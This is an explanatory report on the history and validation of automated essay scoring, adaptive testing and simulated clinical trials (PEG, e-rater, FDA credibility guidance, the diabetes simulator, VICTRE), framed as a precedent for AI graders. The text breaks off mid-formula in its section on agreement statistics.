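# How automated scoring came to be accepted in high-stakes testing, and what AI graders of AI systems should have to show

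## Three automated methods and what acceptance means

The result of a high-stakes test decides something important, such as a licence, a university place or a school's rating. People used to do nearly all the work behind such decisions. They read essays, chose one set of questions for every candidate and, in medicine, tried new treatments on animals and volunteers. Since the 1960s researchers have built software that does parts of this work, and each time someone in authority has had to decide whether to accept the software's results. Three methods, automated essay scoring, computerized adaptive testing and simulated clinical trials, have a record long enough to learn from. An AI grader is an AI system that scores, ranks, or passes or fails the output of another AI system, and anyone who relies on one now has to make the same decision.

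Automated essay scoring is software that predicts the score a trained human would give a written answer. The developer starts with essays that people have already scored, uses a program to measure features of each one, and fits a statistical model that predicts the score from those measurements. The model can then score essays that nobody has read. It replaces a rater, the testing profession's word for a person or system that assigns scores using written criteria. Large testing programmes commonly pay two people to read every essay, so replacing even one of them saves a lot of money.

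An adaptive test is a computer test that picks each question based on the candidate's answers so far. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the candidate's ability, and the test ends when the estimate is precise enough or the candidate reaches the maximum number of questions. It replaces the fixed form, a list of questions that specialists choose in advance and every candidate answers. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so the answers are easy to judge, but because candidates see different questions, the test's owner has to show that their scores still mean the same thing.

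A simulated trial, also called an in silico trial, is a clinical trial run on computer models of patients and treatments. Engineers write equations for processes such as how blood sugar responds to insulin or how a metal implant bends under load. They vary the numbers in those equations to produce a population of virtual patients and run the treatment on each. The result can replace a laboratory bench test, an animal study or part of a trial in people. Developers check the model's predictions against physical measurements, because there is no human judge to imitate.

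### Reliability and validity in one essay test

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a university gives new students forty minutes to write an essay for or against a proposal. Raters score each essay from 1 to 6, and anyone who scores below 4 must take a preparatory writing course. The university wants to know how well a student can build a written argument. That ability is the construct, the property that the score should measure. The raters use a rubric, the written criteria for each score. For example, an essay might earn a 5 for a clear position with relevant reasons, or a 2 for a position it barely supports.

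Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if something irrelevant changed, such as the rater, the day or the topic. Specialists usually express it as a number from 0 to 1. If the scores of any two raters correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters' scores as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.50, averaging two raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging four gives 0.80. Each additional rater costs the same but raises reliability by less than the previous one.

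Validity concerns how a score is used. *Validity of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, 2024) cites Edward Cureton, who in 1951 asked how well a test does the job its users give it, and pointed out that the same test can be highly valid for one purpose and poor for another. Lee Cronbach added in 1971 that one validates an interpretation of the results, never the test itself. A program that scored the university's essays by counting words would be perfectly reliable, because the count for the same essay never varies, but that count would be a bad reason to send anyone to a writing course.

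The university needs a validity argument, the chain of claims and evidence that leads from a score to the decision based on it. This one has at least four links: the rater applied the rubric properly; the student would have earned about the same score on another topic; essays of this kind reflect the writing that university courses demand; and students who score below 4 benefit from the preparatory course. Replacing the rater with a machine directly changes the first link. It can also weaken the link between the essays and university writing, if students start writing for the machine. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) borrows from the measurement theorist Michael Kane the idea that a score is an argument about a piece of writing. When a machine produces the score, the only evidence for that argument is the features the algorithm measures.

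### Why two raters disagree

Human raters are the obvious reference for checking an essay-scoring machine, but their scores are inconsistent. The statistician Francis Edgeworth analysed this problem in 1890. In his example, a candidate who deserved slightly less than 80, the line for honours, might receive 95 from a lenient examiner. Testing specialists now use "severity" for a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than a reference.

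Readers differ in more than severity. In a study published in 1961, Paul Diederich and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind many admissions tests, asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers and gave them no criteria. The readers agreed poorly and fell into schools of thought. Of the two most distinct schools, one valued ideas and the other valued mechanics (grammar, spelling and the like). Two careful and consistent readers can therefore differ because they are measuring different constructs.

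A shared rubric and practice on sample essays reduce disagreement between raters. In 1966, ETS researchers led by Fred Godshalk described such a procedure, called holistic scoring, in which readers give each essay one quick overall judgement instead of adding up separate marks. Large testing programmes adopted it, but raters still disagreed. Education Week (1995) reported a correlation of about 0.50 or 0.60 between two judges' scores in large programmes. Raters also disagree with their own earlier scores when they reread a paper on another day.

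Agreement between raters can also mislead, because raters who share a prejudice will agree with each other. Aull cites research in which typical raters undervalued answers in non-standard English that were functionally equivalent to answers in standard English.

All this limits how closely even an accurate machine can match a human rater. If two raters correlate at 0.50 and their errors are independent, a perfect measure of the quality they are trying to judge would correlate with either of them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. A machine that matches one rater closely may therefore be reproducing that rater's errors, and may be a worse judge than a machine that matches less closely.

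### Project Essay Grade

The idea of machine grading is older than any working system. Haswell's *A Bibliography of Machine Scoring of Student Writing, 1962–2005* starts with remarks Walter Reitman made at a conference in 1962. Ellis Page, a former high-school English teacher who remembered long weekends of grading papers, began the first system, Project Essay Grade (PEG), at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. The College Board, which was paying people to grade hundreds of thousands of essays a year, provided the first funding, and Page published the first results in 1966.

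Page called the qualities that a human reader cares about "trins", from "intrinsic", and the countable features that stand in for them "proxes", from "approximation". For example, the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for aptness of word choice. A year after the first results, Page set out the procedure in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 proxes in each. Multiple regression, a standard method for predicting one quantity from several others, then found the weights for the proxes that best reproduced the teachers' judgements.

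The combined prediction correlated with those judgements at 0.71. The strongest single proxes were variation in word length (0.53) and average word length (0.51). Common words correlated negatively with the judgements (−0.48), while commas and essay length correlated positively (0.34 and 0.32). The correlation for spelling errors was weaker than one might guess (−0.21).

A harder trial used weights from one group of 138 essays to grade 138 essays by other students. Page printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer), asked which one was the computer, and called the five practically indistinguishable. The average correlation was 0.55 among the teachers and 0.50 between the computer and the teachers. The computer therefore did as well as the teacher who agreed least with the others, which is respectable, though the teachers' agreement with one another was a low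 standard to meet.

Critics had told Page that a computer might be able to judge mechanics but would fail to judge originality. He had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight ratings for each trait of each essay. After statistical corrections, including one for the teachers' unreliability, the same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings with a correlation of 0.78 and the mechanics ratings with a correlation of 0.69. Page concluded that the human ratings were the problem with creativity. Those ratings were weak. The eight creativity ratings together had a reliability of 0.72, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies about 0.24 for one teacher alone. But teachers asked to rate creativity may also have been partly rewarding long words and fluent prose, and the computer may have found the same cues. The correlations cannot show which explanation is right. Page acknowledged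 that his programs largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words inside each sentence would have left most of the 30 counts unchanged.

Writing teachers were mostly unimpressed. Haswell recalls in *Automatons and Automated Scoring* that the profession quickly wrote the project off as trivial and misguided. Williamson notes that, of two reviewers in a leading journal in 1969, Ken Macrorie was dismissive, while Don Coombs was sceptical but saw some potential. Arthur Daigon made the best forecast, predicting in 1966 that the first practical use would be in large-scale tests whose essays are never returned to their writers.

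In a retrospective chapter in Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), Page sorted the objections to machine scoring into three kinds. Humanist objectors held that a computer cannot understand or appreciate an essay. Defensive objectors worried that playful or hostile students would try to fool it. Construct objectors complained that it counts the wrong things. Page replied to the last group that testing programmes drop human raters whose scores correlate badly with their colleagues', so a machine that passes the same check deserves the same trust. But a human rater who agrees with colleagues has presumably read the essay, whereas a machine may agree by measuring proxies that stop tracking quality once writers learn what they are. Page conceded that his later research on a teacher-certification test covered only essays written in good faith, and that most high-stakes programmes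 still kept at least one human reading.

By Page's account, PEG stopped for logistical reasons. Someone had to punch every essay onto cards, few students had access to a computer, and government funders had turned to other priorities. The project was dormant through the 1970s and early 1980s.

### Who can accept or refuse

PEG's scores correlated well with teachers' scores, but this was not enough to bring it into use. It would not have been enough even if computers had been cheap, because several parties can each accept or reject an automated scoring method.

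The test owner, the body that commissions a test and reports its scores, decides whether to use the machine, and weighs cost and speed along with accuracy. A regulator has power over the owner or the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can reject an application for a medical device if it does not trust the simulation supporting the application. Courts usually get involved only after somebody has lost something because of a score, and they consider whether the procedure was lawful and fair. The people scored can seldom veto the machine, but they can appeal, sue, take a different test or learn to write in ways the machine scores highly. The public acts indirectly, through legislators, school boards and newspapers.

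These parties want different things. McAllister and White, in *Interested Complicities*, describe researchers, sellers, adopters and users of essay scoring, each with a separate stake in its success. Haswell complains that vendors courted legislators and administrators and bypassed teachers and students, so an owner's acceptance can look like everyone's. No single kind of evidence persuades all the parties. Williamson observes that when English scholars tried out a scoring program and criticised what they found, measurement specialists did not regard the exercise as structured inquiry. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Essays get the electronic red pen* in January 1999, Dennis Baron, who chaired the English department at the University of Illinois, said, "I don't think students really want machines reading what they write." The specialists' correlations did little to answer that objection.

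### Degrees of acceptance

An owner who accepts automated scoring still has to decide how much the final result can depend on the machine's score. Essay scoring has five workable arrangements, ranging from the most cautious to the least.

| Degree | What the owner does with the machine score | Effect on a person's result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control only | Compares it with human scores afterwards, to find raters who drift or make mistakes | None directly |
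| Check score | Sends the essay to a second human if the machine and the first human differ widely | Indirect; humans set every reported score |
| One of two raters | Combines it with one human score and calls in another human for large disagreements | Direct, with a human score beside it |
| Sole rater with human sampling | Reports it for most essays and has humans read a sample | Direct; a human sees some essays |
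| Sole rater | Reports it for every essay | Direct; a human reads only on appeal, if at all |

The article in which Baron objected described ETS's plan for the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), the entrance test for business schools. One human and one computer would grade each essay, and the grade would stand if they agreed, which is the third degree of acceptance. Aull names WritePlacer, a college placement test, as a case in which software alone sets the score. Placement usually carries lower stakes than admission because a misplaced student can often switch courses.

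Uses further down the table require more proof. A faulty check score wastes a human reading or misses an essay that needed one, while a faulty score from a sole rater becomes the person's result. Simulated trials allow a similar gradation, because a simulation can accompany, shrink or replace a physical experiment. Adaptive tests allow fewer intermediate options, because the software has to choose the next question before any human could review the choice.

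### The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing

Three American bodies write the nearest thing to a common rulebook for educational tests: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). It is professional guidance, not law. The current edition, *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014), opens with chapters on validity, reliability and fairness, then covers test design, scoring, documentation and the rights of test takers. The APA published a forerunner in 1954. The three bodies have worked jointly since 1966, the year of Page's first articles, and published later editions in 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014, according to their *History of the Standards*.

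The 2014 edition predates graders built on large language models. In June 2024, the three bodies named a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues found respondents who asked for the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation.

### Chronology

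Thirty-three years separate Page's first articles from the GMAT's use of a machine score. The main dates for the three methods are these:

- 1962: Reitman raises the possibility of grading essays by machine.
- 1964–1966: Page starts Project Essay Grade and publishes its first results.
- 1993: ETS introduces an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school.
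- 1994: American nursing regulators make their licensing examination adaptive.
- 1999: ETS begins using its e-rater program alongside a human rater on GMAT essays.
- 2008: The FDA accepts a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control systems.
- 2023: The FDA issues final guidance on assessing the credibility of computer models in medical device applications.

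## Defining the decision and the risk: simulated trials

A computer model of a metal implant can be accurate enough to help a company choose among five early designs but too crude to show a regulator that the chosen design is safe. Cronbach's point about validating interpretations applies to simulations as well as tests, and engineers who model medical devices have built it into a written procedure. Before anyone measures a model's accuracy, its developer states which decision the output will inform and what harm a wrong decision could do.

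The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee on the subject in 2010, according to *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021). Its standard, V&V 40 (short for verification and validation), appeared in 2018. The FDA based its guidance for manufacturers on that standard and issued the final version in November 2023 as *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions*. The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding. They cover models built from equations for physics or physiology, and exclude machine learning and other models fitted to data.

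### The question and the context of use

A manufacturer starts with the question of interest, the specific decision that the model will help to make. In the FDA's webinar on its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), senior scientist Pras Pathmanathan said this question should be narrow and concern the device or the patient, never the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but a manufacturer could ask whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture (cracking from repeated loading) under the worst squeezing forces it is likely to meet in the body.

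The context of use comes next. It states precisely what the model's output will be used for and what other evidence will be used with it. For the implant, the manufacturer would name the type of model, its main inputs and their sources, the outputs used to answer the question, and any bench, animal or clinical data that will also be used. The next step depends on this last item, which is easy to leave out.

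### Model risk

Model risk is the possibility that a simulation leads someone to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence, which is how much the simulation counts in the decision compared with other evidence. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (2024), by researchers from the FDA, universities and engineering companies, proposes example scales for both. The influence scale has six levels. At the lowest, the simulation's output is background information. In the middle, it weighs as much as the other evidence, and at the top it is the only evidence. The consequence scale combines the severity of harm, from a minor injury that needs no treatment to sudden death, with its probability, from below 0.01% to 10% or more.

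The FDA wants manufacturers to judge the consequence without regard to how they use the model. If an implant breaks inside an artery, the patient is just as badly off whether the company relied on a simulation or a laboratory test. A company can lower its model risk by adding other evidence, but not by arguing that the consequences are mild because the model plays a small part.

The same reasoning applies to software that runs a simulation during a patient's treatment. In the webinar, Pathmanathan rated the simulation's influence as lower when a clinician also consults other information, and as high when the output alone determines the therapy.

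The manufacturer then sets credibility goals for how thorough each check must be. V&V 40 has 23 "credibility factors", such as the number of physical samples in an experiment, and each factor has levels of increasing rigour. For samples, the levels are a single specimen, several specimens, and enough for a statistical estimate. A medium model risk would justify the middle level. These choices involve judgement, and the guidance lets manufacturers define their own factors and levels, so a company could set itself easy goals. To guard against this, the FDA recommends that companies submit the whole plan for comment before they run the studies, with a written argument that the plan would be adequate.

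After the studies, the manufacturer judges adequacy again, using their results. If the model missed a goal, the manufacturer may still argue that the evidence is good enough, for instance because the predictions lie far from the safety threshold. The last of the guidance's nine steps is to write a self-contained report on the model's credibility.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

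Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, which requires no real-world data. Engineers run the code on a problem with a known exact answer and see whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts. With a second-order method, for example, halving the spacing of the grid on which the computer solves the equations should cut the error to about a quarter. They then estimate the numerical error in the problem they care about, usually by refining the grid until the answer stops changing.

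Validation checks whether the equations describe reality well enough for the decision. It requires real observations that are independent of the data used to build the model. Tuning a model until it fits an experiment is calibration, which the FDA accepts as supporting evidence but not as a substitute for validation.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a model's output could be wrong because of uncertainty in its inputs, assumptions and numerical solution. Viceconti and colleagues regard a model as suspect if it agrees well with an experiment but has large uncertainty, because the agreement could be luck.

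A model can be validated well but on the wrong thing. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone remodels around an artificial hip. Engineers might validate it by measuring strain in a synthetic bone under a controlled load, but it is meant to predict changes in living bone across many patients. In the standard, applicability means how closely the validation matches the context of use, and the manufacturer has to argue for it separately.

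The FDA sorts the possible evidence into eight categories, which it does not rank:

- tests of the code;
- calibration results;
- validation against bench tests;
- validation against animals or individual patients;
- validation against population data;
- realistic behaviour that nobody built into the model;
- scientific arguments that the model is plausible;
- estimates of numerical error and uncertainty in the final simulations.

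### One implant, two contexts of use

Suppose a company uses a computer model to predict whether a new stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, will resist fatigue fracture. The model calculates a safety factor, which is the repeated strain the metal can endure divided by the largest strain the model predicts. The stent passes if this factor is above 1. A fracture could require another operation, and the company estimates that a wrong answer would harm between 0.1% and 1% of patients.

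In one version of the plan, the company uses the model to find the stent size and loading most likely to cause a fracture, then runs long fatigue tests on real stents under those conditions. In the other, the company relies on the model instead of fatigue tests, but still needs short bench experiments to validate it. The FDA doesn't set a fixed level of evidence for either case, so the entries below are examples of reasonable choices.

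| | Model beside fatigue tests | Model as the only evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Medium | High |
| Consequence of a wrong answer | Severe harm, occasional | Severe harm, occasional |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Verification | Published tests of the code; grid refinement on one stent size | The company's own tests against exact solutions; grid refinement on every size |
| Validation samples | Several stents of one size | Enough stents of each size for a statistical estimate |
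| Quantity compared | Force needed to squeeze the stent | Squeezing force, and strain at the points where cracks start |
| Uncertainty | Vary the most important inputs one at a time | Combine uncertainty in metal, shape and load into a range for the safety factor |

The row on the quantity compared matters because a model can reproduce the overall force and still misjudge the strain at one small bend, where a crack would begin. The company might catch this mistake if a stent breaks during fatigue tests, but nothing else in the plan would reveal it before patients receive the device.

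The verdict also depends on the model's uncertainty. If the model predicts a safety factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.5, the true value could be 0.9, which fails. The company might still be able to defend its stent if it had good fatigue tests, but not with the model alone. But physical tests are expensive, which explains the appeal of a model. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stents would fracture, a company would have to test 299 and see none break.

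Medtronic used simulation alongside other evidence for its Micra pacemaker, which sits entirely inside the heart and attaches with four small metal hooks. Fatigue damage takes years to appear, so a clinical trial would need very long follow-up. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company combined laboratory data with 50 million simulations that varied the conditions of use and the strength of the metal.

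### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The most influential precedent, ten years before V&V 40, was a simulator for testing artificial pancreas algorithms. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets how much insulin the pump delivers. A bad algorithm can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so developers had to test their algorithms on animals before testing them on people. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padua built the simulator to replace the animal tests, and the FDA accepted it for that purpose in 2008.

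The 2008 version represents a patient with 26 adjustable parameters and 13 differential equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. Its designers created 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. They drew each patient's parameters from a joint distribution to preserve the relationships between them, since drawing each parameter separately could produce patients who could not exist. A developer connects the control algorithm to models of the sensor and the pump, then runs the combination on each virtual patient. One simulated day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of methods for controlling blood glucose.

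The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials (the tests that come before trials in people) of certain insulin treatments, which *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* says include artificial pancreases, new forms of insulin and glucose sensors. The simulator replaced the animal stage, and trials in people came afterwards, so *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* overstates the case when it describes early adoption of a device based solely on simulations. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, but the simulator can expose unstable algorithms and rule out poor ones.

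In V&V 40's terms, the simulator had high influence over a decision with limited consequences. It could be the only evidence that an algorithm was ready for human testing, but doctors supervising the trial would probably catch a mistake. This helps explain why the FDA could accept a model with a considerable gap. The 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains. A 2017 version added the daily cycle. The omission would have mattered much more if anyone had used the early simulator to approve a device for home use.

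The 2008 acceptance did not make the simulator suitable for every later question about diabetes. Before researchers could use it to compare two long-acting insulins, they had to add a model of how the body absorbs insulin degludec, which they built with data from patients who had taken repeated doses of the drug.

### The VICTRE breast-imaging trial

Badano, Graff and colleagues, all at the FDA, tried to simulate something closer to a complete clinical trial. Digital mammography produces a flat X-ray image of the breast, while digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Siemens had asked the FDA to approve tomosynthesis on one of its machines as a replacement for mammography, and had supported the application with a human trial comparing the two. The researchers repeated the comparison entirely by computer in the Virtual Imaging Clinical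 Trial for Regulatory Evaluation (VICTRE), reported in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018).

The simulated trial used 2,986 virtual breasts in four density classes, with lesions inserted into about two-thirds of them. The lesions were solid masses or clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. A physics program traced simulated X-rays through each breast to produce images of both kinds. Thirty computer readers, each trained on a different sample, then judged whether a lesion was present.

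Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a lesion more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Human trial | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 326 women | 2,986 virtual patients |
| Readers | 31 radiologists | 30 computer readers |
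| AUC, mammography | 0.818 (0.019) | 0.901 (0.006) |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.861 (0.019) | 0.960 (0.004) |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.043 (0.017) | 0.059 (0.006) |
| Gain, masses | 0.065 (0.017) | 0.090 (0.008) |
| Gain, microcalcifications | −0.047 (0.032) | 0.027 (0.004) |
| Duration | About 4 years | 1.75 years |

The overall gains agree well, since the gap between them is smaller than its standard error. Badano and colleagues also call the results by lesion type consistent, because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with microcalcifications in both trials. But for microcalcifications, tomosynthesis did better in the simulated trial and worse in the human one. The human result is too imprecise to show that tomosynthesis is worse, but the gap between the trials is 0.074, about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in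 45 comparisons. With several subgroups to compare, this is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the simulation was wrong.

Three differences between the simulated and human trials could explain this. A tomosynthesis scan takes much longer than a mammogram, so a patient's movement may blur it more, but the virtual patients never moved. The simulated masses were all 5 millimetres across, whereas most lesions in the human trial were larger than 10. The computer readers also had an easier task. Badano (2021) acknowledges in *In silico imaging clinical trials* that they knew exactly where to look, while the radiologists had to search the whole image.

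VICTRE's small standard errors can also give a false impression of certainty. They describe variation among virtual patients and computer readers. Simulating more cases shrinks the standard errors but does not reduce an error in the model itself, such as the missing movement.

VICTRE was a retrospective demonstration, and no approval depended on it. The FDA based its decision about the Siemens machine on the human trial, and Badano and colleagues concluded that the simulated data would have led to a similar one. Before the simulated trial, they adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, without looking at tomosynthesis results. The simulated trial was therefore a fairer test of the difference between the methods than of either method's absolute performance. They estimated that the simulated trial needed a third of the resources of the human trial,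 and cautioned that the findings do not apply directly to other imaging systems.

Another replication involved a human trial whose result contradicted its organisers' hypothesis. The trial compared two manufacturers' implantable defibrillators, devices that shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Researchers ran both devices' detection algorithms on more than 11,000 simulated hearts and got the same result. This is better evidence for the simulation than reproducing an expected result would be, although the modellers were again working on a trial that had already finished.

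### Checking the parts before the whole

A simulated trial that matches a human trial may still contain errors that happen to cancel out. VICTRE's overall result would have looked equally reassuring if nobody had separated masses from microcalcifications. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore propose that developers validate each submodel, meaning each component of the simulation, before they rely on the complete trial. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical trial of a pacemaker lead, the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart:

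1. Engineers bend real leads on a laboratory bench and compare the measurements with the model of the lead.
2. They build heart models from individual patients' scans, then compare the predicted heartbeat with moving images of the same patients' hearts.
3. They put the lead model inside the heart models and compare its predicted motion with X-ray video taken after surgery.
4. They check the statistical model that converts physical quantities, such as stress, into outcomes that matter to patients.
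5. They generate the full set of virtual patients and compare its averages and spread with data from the real population.

The order helps engineers locate a fault. If the combined model fails at the third stage after both parts have passed alone, the fault is probably in how the lead and the heart interact. Numerical checks also need to cover more than one patient, because a grid that gives an error below 1% for a typical heart may give a much larger error for an unusual one.

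At the last stage, how the virtual patients differ from real ones affects what the simulation can be used for. Virtual patients often vary less than real ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that a simulation with the right average but too narrow a spread might help to design a human trial but should probably not replace one. Too wide a spread may be tolerable in a safety study, where unrealistic extremes only make the test harder.

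The proposal's weak point is the fourth stage, which converts the simulation's output into a clinical outcome. A simulation usually predicts stress, temperature or blood flow, while a clinical trial measures deaths, pain or hospital stays. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no example in which anyone had validated this conversion, or a model of a clinician's behaviour, against independent data. They also concede that the workflow may seem burdensome. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* suggests easing the burden by collecting evidence during the laboratory, animal and early human studies that manufacturers already run. The paper would also sometimes let a developer skip rigorous validation of the complete trial if every part had passed, but that looks risky where the parts interact strongly.

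Statisticians can adjust a simulation's influence on a human trial while the trial is running. In a method that Pathmanathan and colleagues review, virtual patients supplement real ones in a study of fractured heart leads. The closer the simulated fracture rate is to the rate in real patients, the more weight the virtual patients get, up to a fixed maximum. If the rates differ greatly, the virtual patients get no weight. The method also treats predicting too few fractures as worse than predicting too many.

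### What weak submissions lack

According to the summary of the FDA's 2023 guidance, submissions that use simulation evidence often lack a clear rationale for why the model is credible in its context of use, though the FDA does not name a rejected product. A manufacturer may have an accurate model and still fail to show that it is accurate for the decision at hand.

A study of drug safety shows how such a gap can arise. Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking the channels through which charged particles enter and leave its cells. In 2011 Mirams and colleagues simulated the effects of 31 compounds on five existing models of rabbit, dog and human heart cells, and used the results to sort the compounds by risk. Balmus, Wang and colleagues point out in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) that nobody had recalibrated the cell models for that purpose. The 2011 study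 was a proof of concept and no regulator refused it, but a company submitting the same work today would have to explain why models built for other research suited this decision. In 2013 the FDA and other organisations began a joint programme to develop standard simulations and laboratory tests for drugs' effects on heart rhythm.

### Regulators' position in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since applied the same opening steps to drugs and to AI. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its seven steps start with the question of interest and the context of use, according to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*. The draft extends the approach to the data-driven models that the device guidance leaves out. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development*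 (2026), by the software company IntuitionLabs. The company's summary adds that a human's power to override a model does not by itself make the risk low.

In April 2025 the FDA also announced a plan to phase out animal-testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies (a class of laboratory-made proteins) and some other drugs. Computer models of toxicity are among the intended replacements. The diabetes simulator is an encouraging precedent, but it covered one disease with unusually well-understood physiology, and a new drug can cause harm in ways that nobody has modelled.

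The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree common rules, has written a guideline called M15 on the use of models in drug development. It adopts the terms question of interest, context of use, influence and consequence. Balmus and colleagues assessed examples from five organ systems against M15's criteria and found that readiness varied widely, with heart and liver models comparatively established and others at an early stage. They also note that simulated trials leave out much of what happens in ordinary medical care, such as patients skipping doses or taking other medicines.

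The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can issue a qualification opinion, which accepts a method for a stated use in drug development. In March 2025 it issued its first for an AI tool, AIM-NASH, which reads images of liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a severe form of fatty liver disease. The EMA accepted the tool for use with one expert pathologist who verifies each reading. The evidence showed that these verified readings varied less than those from the usual procedure, which relies on a consensus of three pathologists.

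## Comparing machine scores with human scores

Essay quality can't be physically measured, so developers of automated essay scoring compare the machine's scores with those of human raters. The result depends heavily on which human score they use as the reference and which statistic they use to summarise agreement. The best-documented example is e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program.

### How e-rater scores an essay

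Like Project Essay Grade, e-rater is a feature-based engine, and its features are what Page called proxes. The first version had more than 60 of them and used a different selection for each prompt, the question or topic that candidates write about. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, describe a second version that uses the same ten or so features every time:

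- Grammar, usage, mechanics and style each have a feature that measures the rate of errors or stylistic faults. To find grammar errors, the program looks for pairs of neighbouring words that are much rarer in a large collection of edited text than one would expect.
- For organisation, the program labels parts of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion, and compares them with a standard five-paragraph essay. A missing conclusion lowers the result, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it.
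- Development is the average length of those parts.
- Two features measure how advanced the vocabulary is and how long the words are.
- Two more compare the essay's words with those in essays on the same prompt that humans have already scored.

Long essays contain more errors because they contain more words, so e-rater divides each error count by the number of words. Because many essays have no errors of a given kind and the raw rates bunch up at zero, it adds one to the count before dividing, then takes the logarithm of the result. Adding one slightly favours longer essays, though the designers meant the feature to be independent of length. For example, a 300-word essay with one error gets the same rate (2/300) as an error-free essay of 150 words (1/150).

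ETS finds the weight for each feature by multiple regression, as Page did. The score is the sum of the weighted features plus a constant. A prompt-specific model uses weights fitted to one prompt, while a generic model uses the same weights for many prompts. With a generic model, a test owner can introduce a new prompt without first collecting and scoring hundreds of essays on it.

The program follows this procedure without understanding the essay. It can detect that a paragraph is where a supporting idea should be, but it can't judge whether the idea supports anything.

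### Use on the GMAT and the GRE

ETS began using e-rater on the GMAT in February 1999, as one of two raters alongside a human. In 2008, it took a more cautious approach on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), using e-rater only to check the human score. If the two scores differ too much, a second human reads the essay, and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. Limiting second human readings to these essays can save a lot, because GRE candidates wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012 (Zhang, 2013, *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*).

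*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) reports an early test of the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The study compared four ways of scoring one occasion by how well they predicted the all-human score from the other.

| Scoring of each essay on the other occasion | Final scores within half a point of the reference |
|---|---|
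| One human | 72.9% |
| One human, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two humans | 76.6% |
| One human combined with e-rater | 77.7% |

The checked scores predicted human scores on different essays written another day nearly as well as scores from two humans did, although only about 15% of essays needed a second reading. This is a better test than comparing e-rater's score with a human's on the same essay, because e-rater could improve the prediction only by measuring something about a person's writing that humans would also notice in that person's other essays. Combining one human's score with e-rater's gave the best predictions, but ETS didn't adopt that option for the GRE.

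### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a human and a machine each score the same 100 essays from 1 to 3.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Human 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get identical scores, here (15 + 40 + 25) / 100, or 80%. It is simple to understand but easy to inflate, since a machine that gave every essay a 2 regardless of its content would reach 50%.

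Correlation measures how consistently the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If *h* and *m* are the human and machine scores for an essay, and *h̄* and *m̄* are their averages, the formula is:

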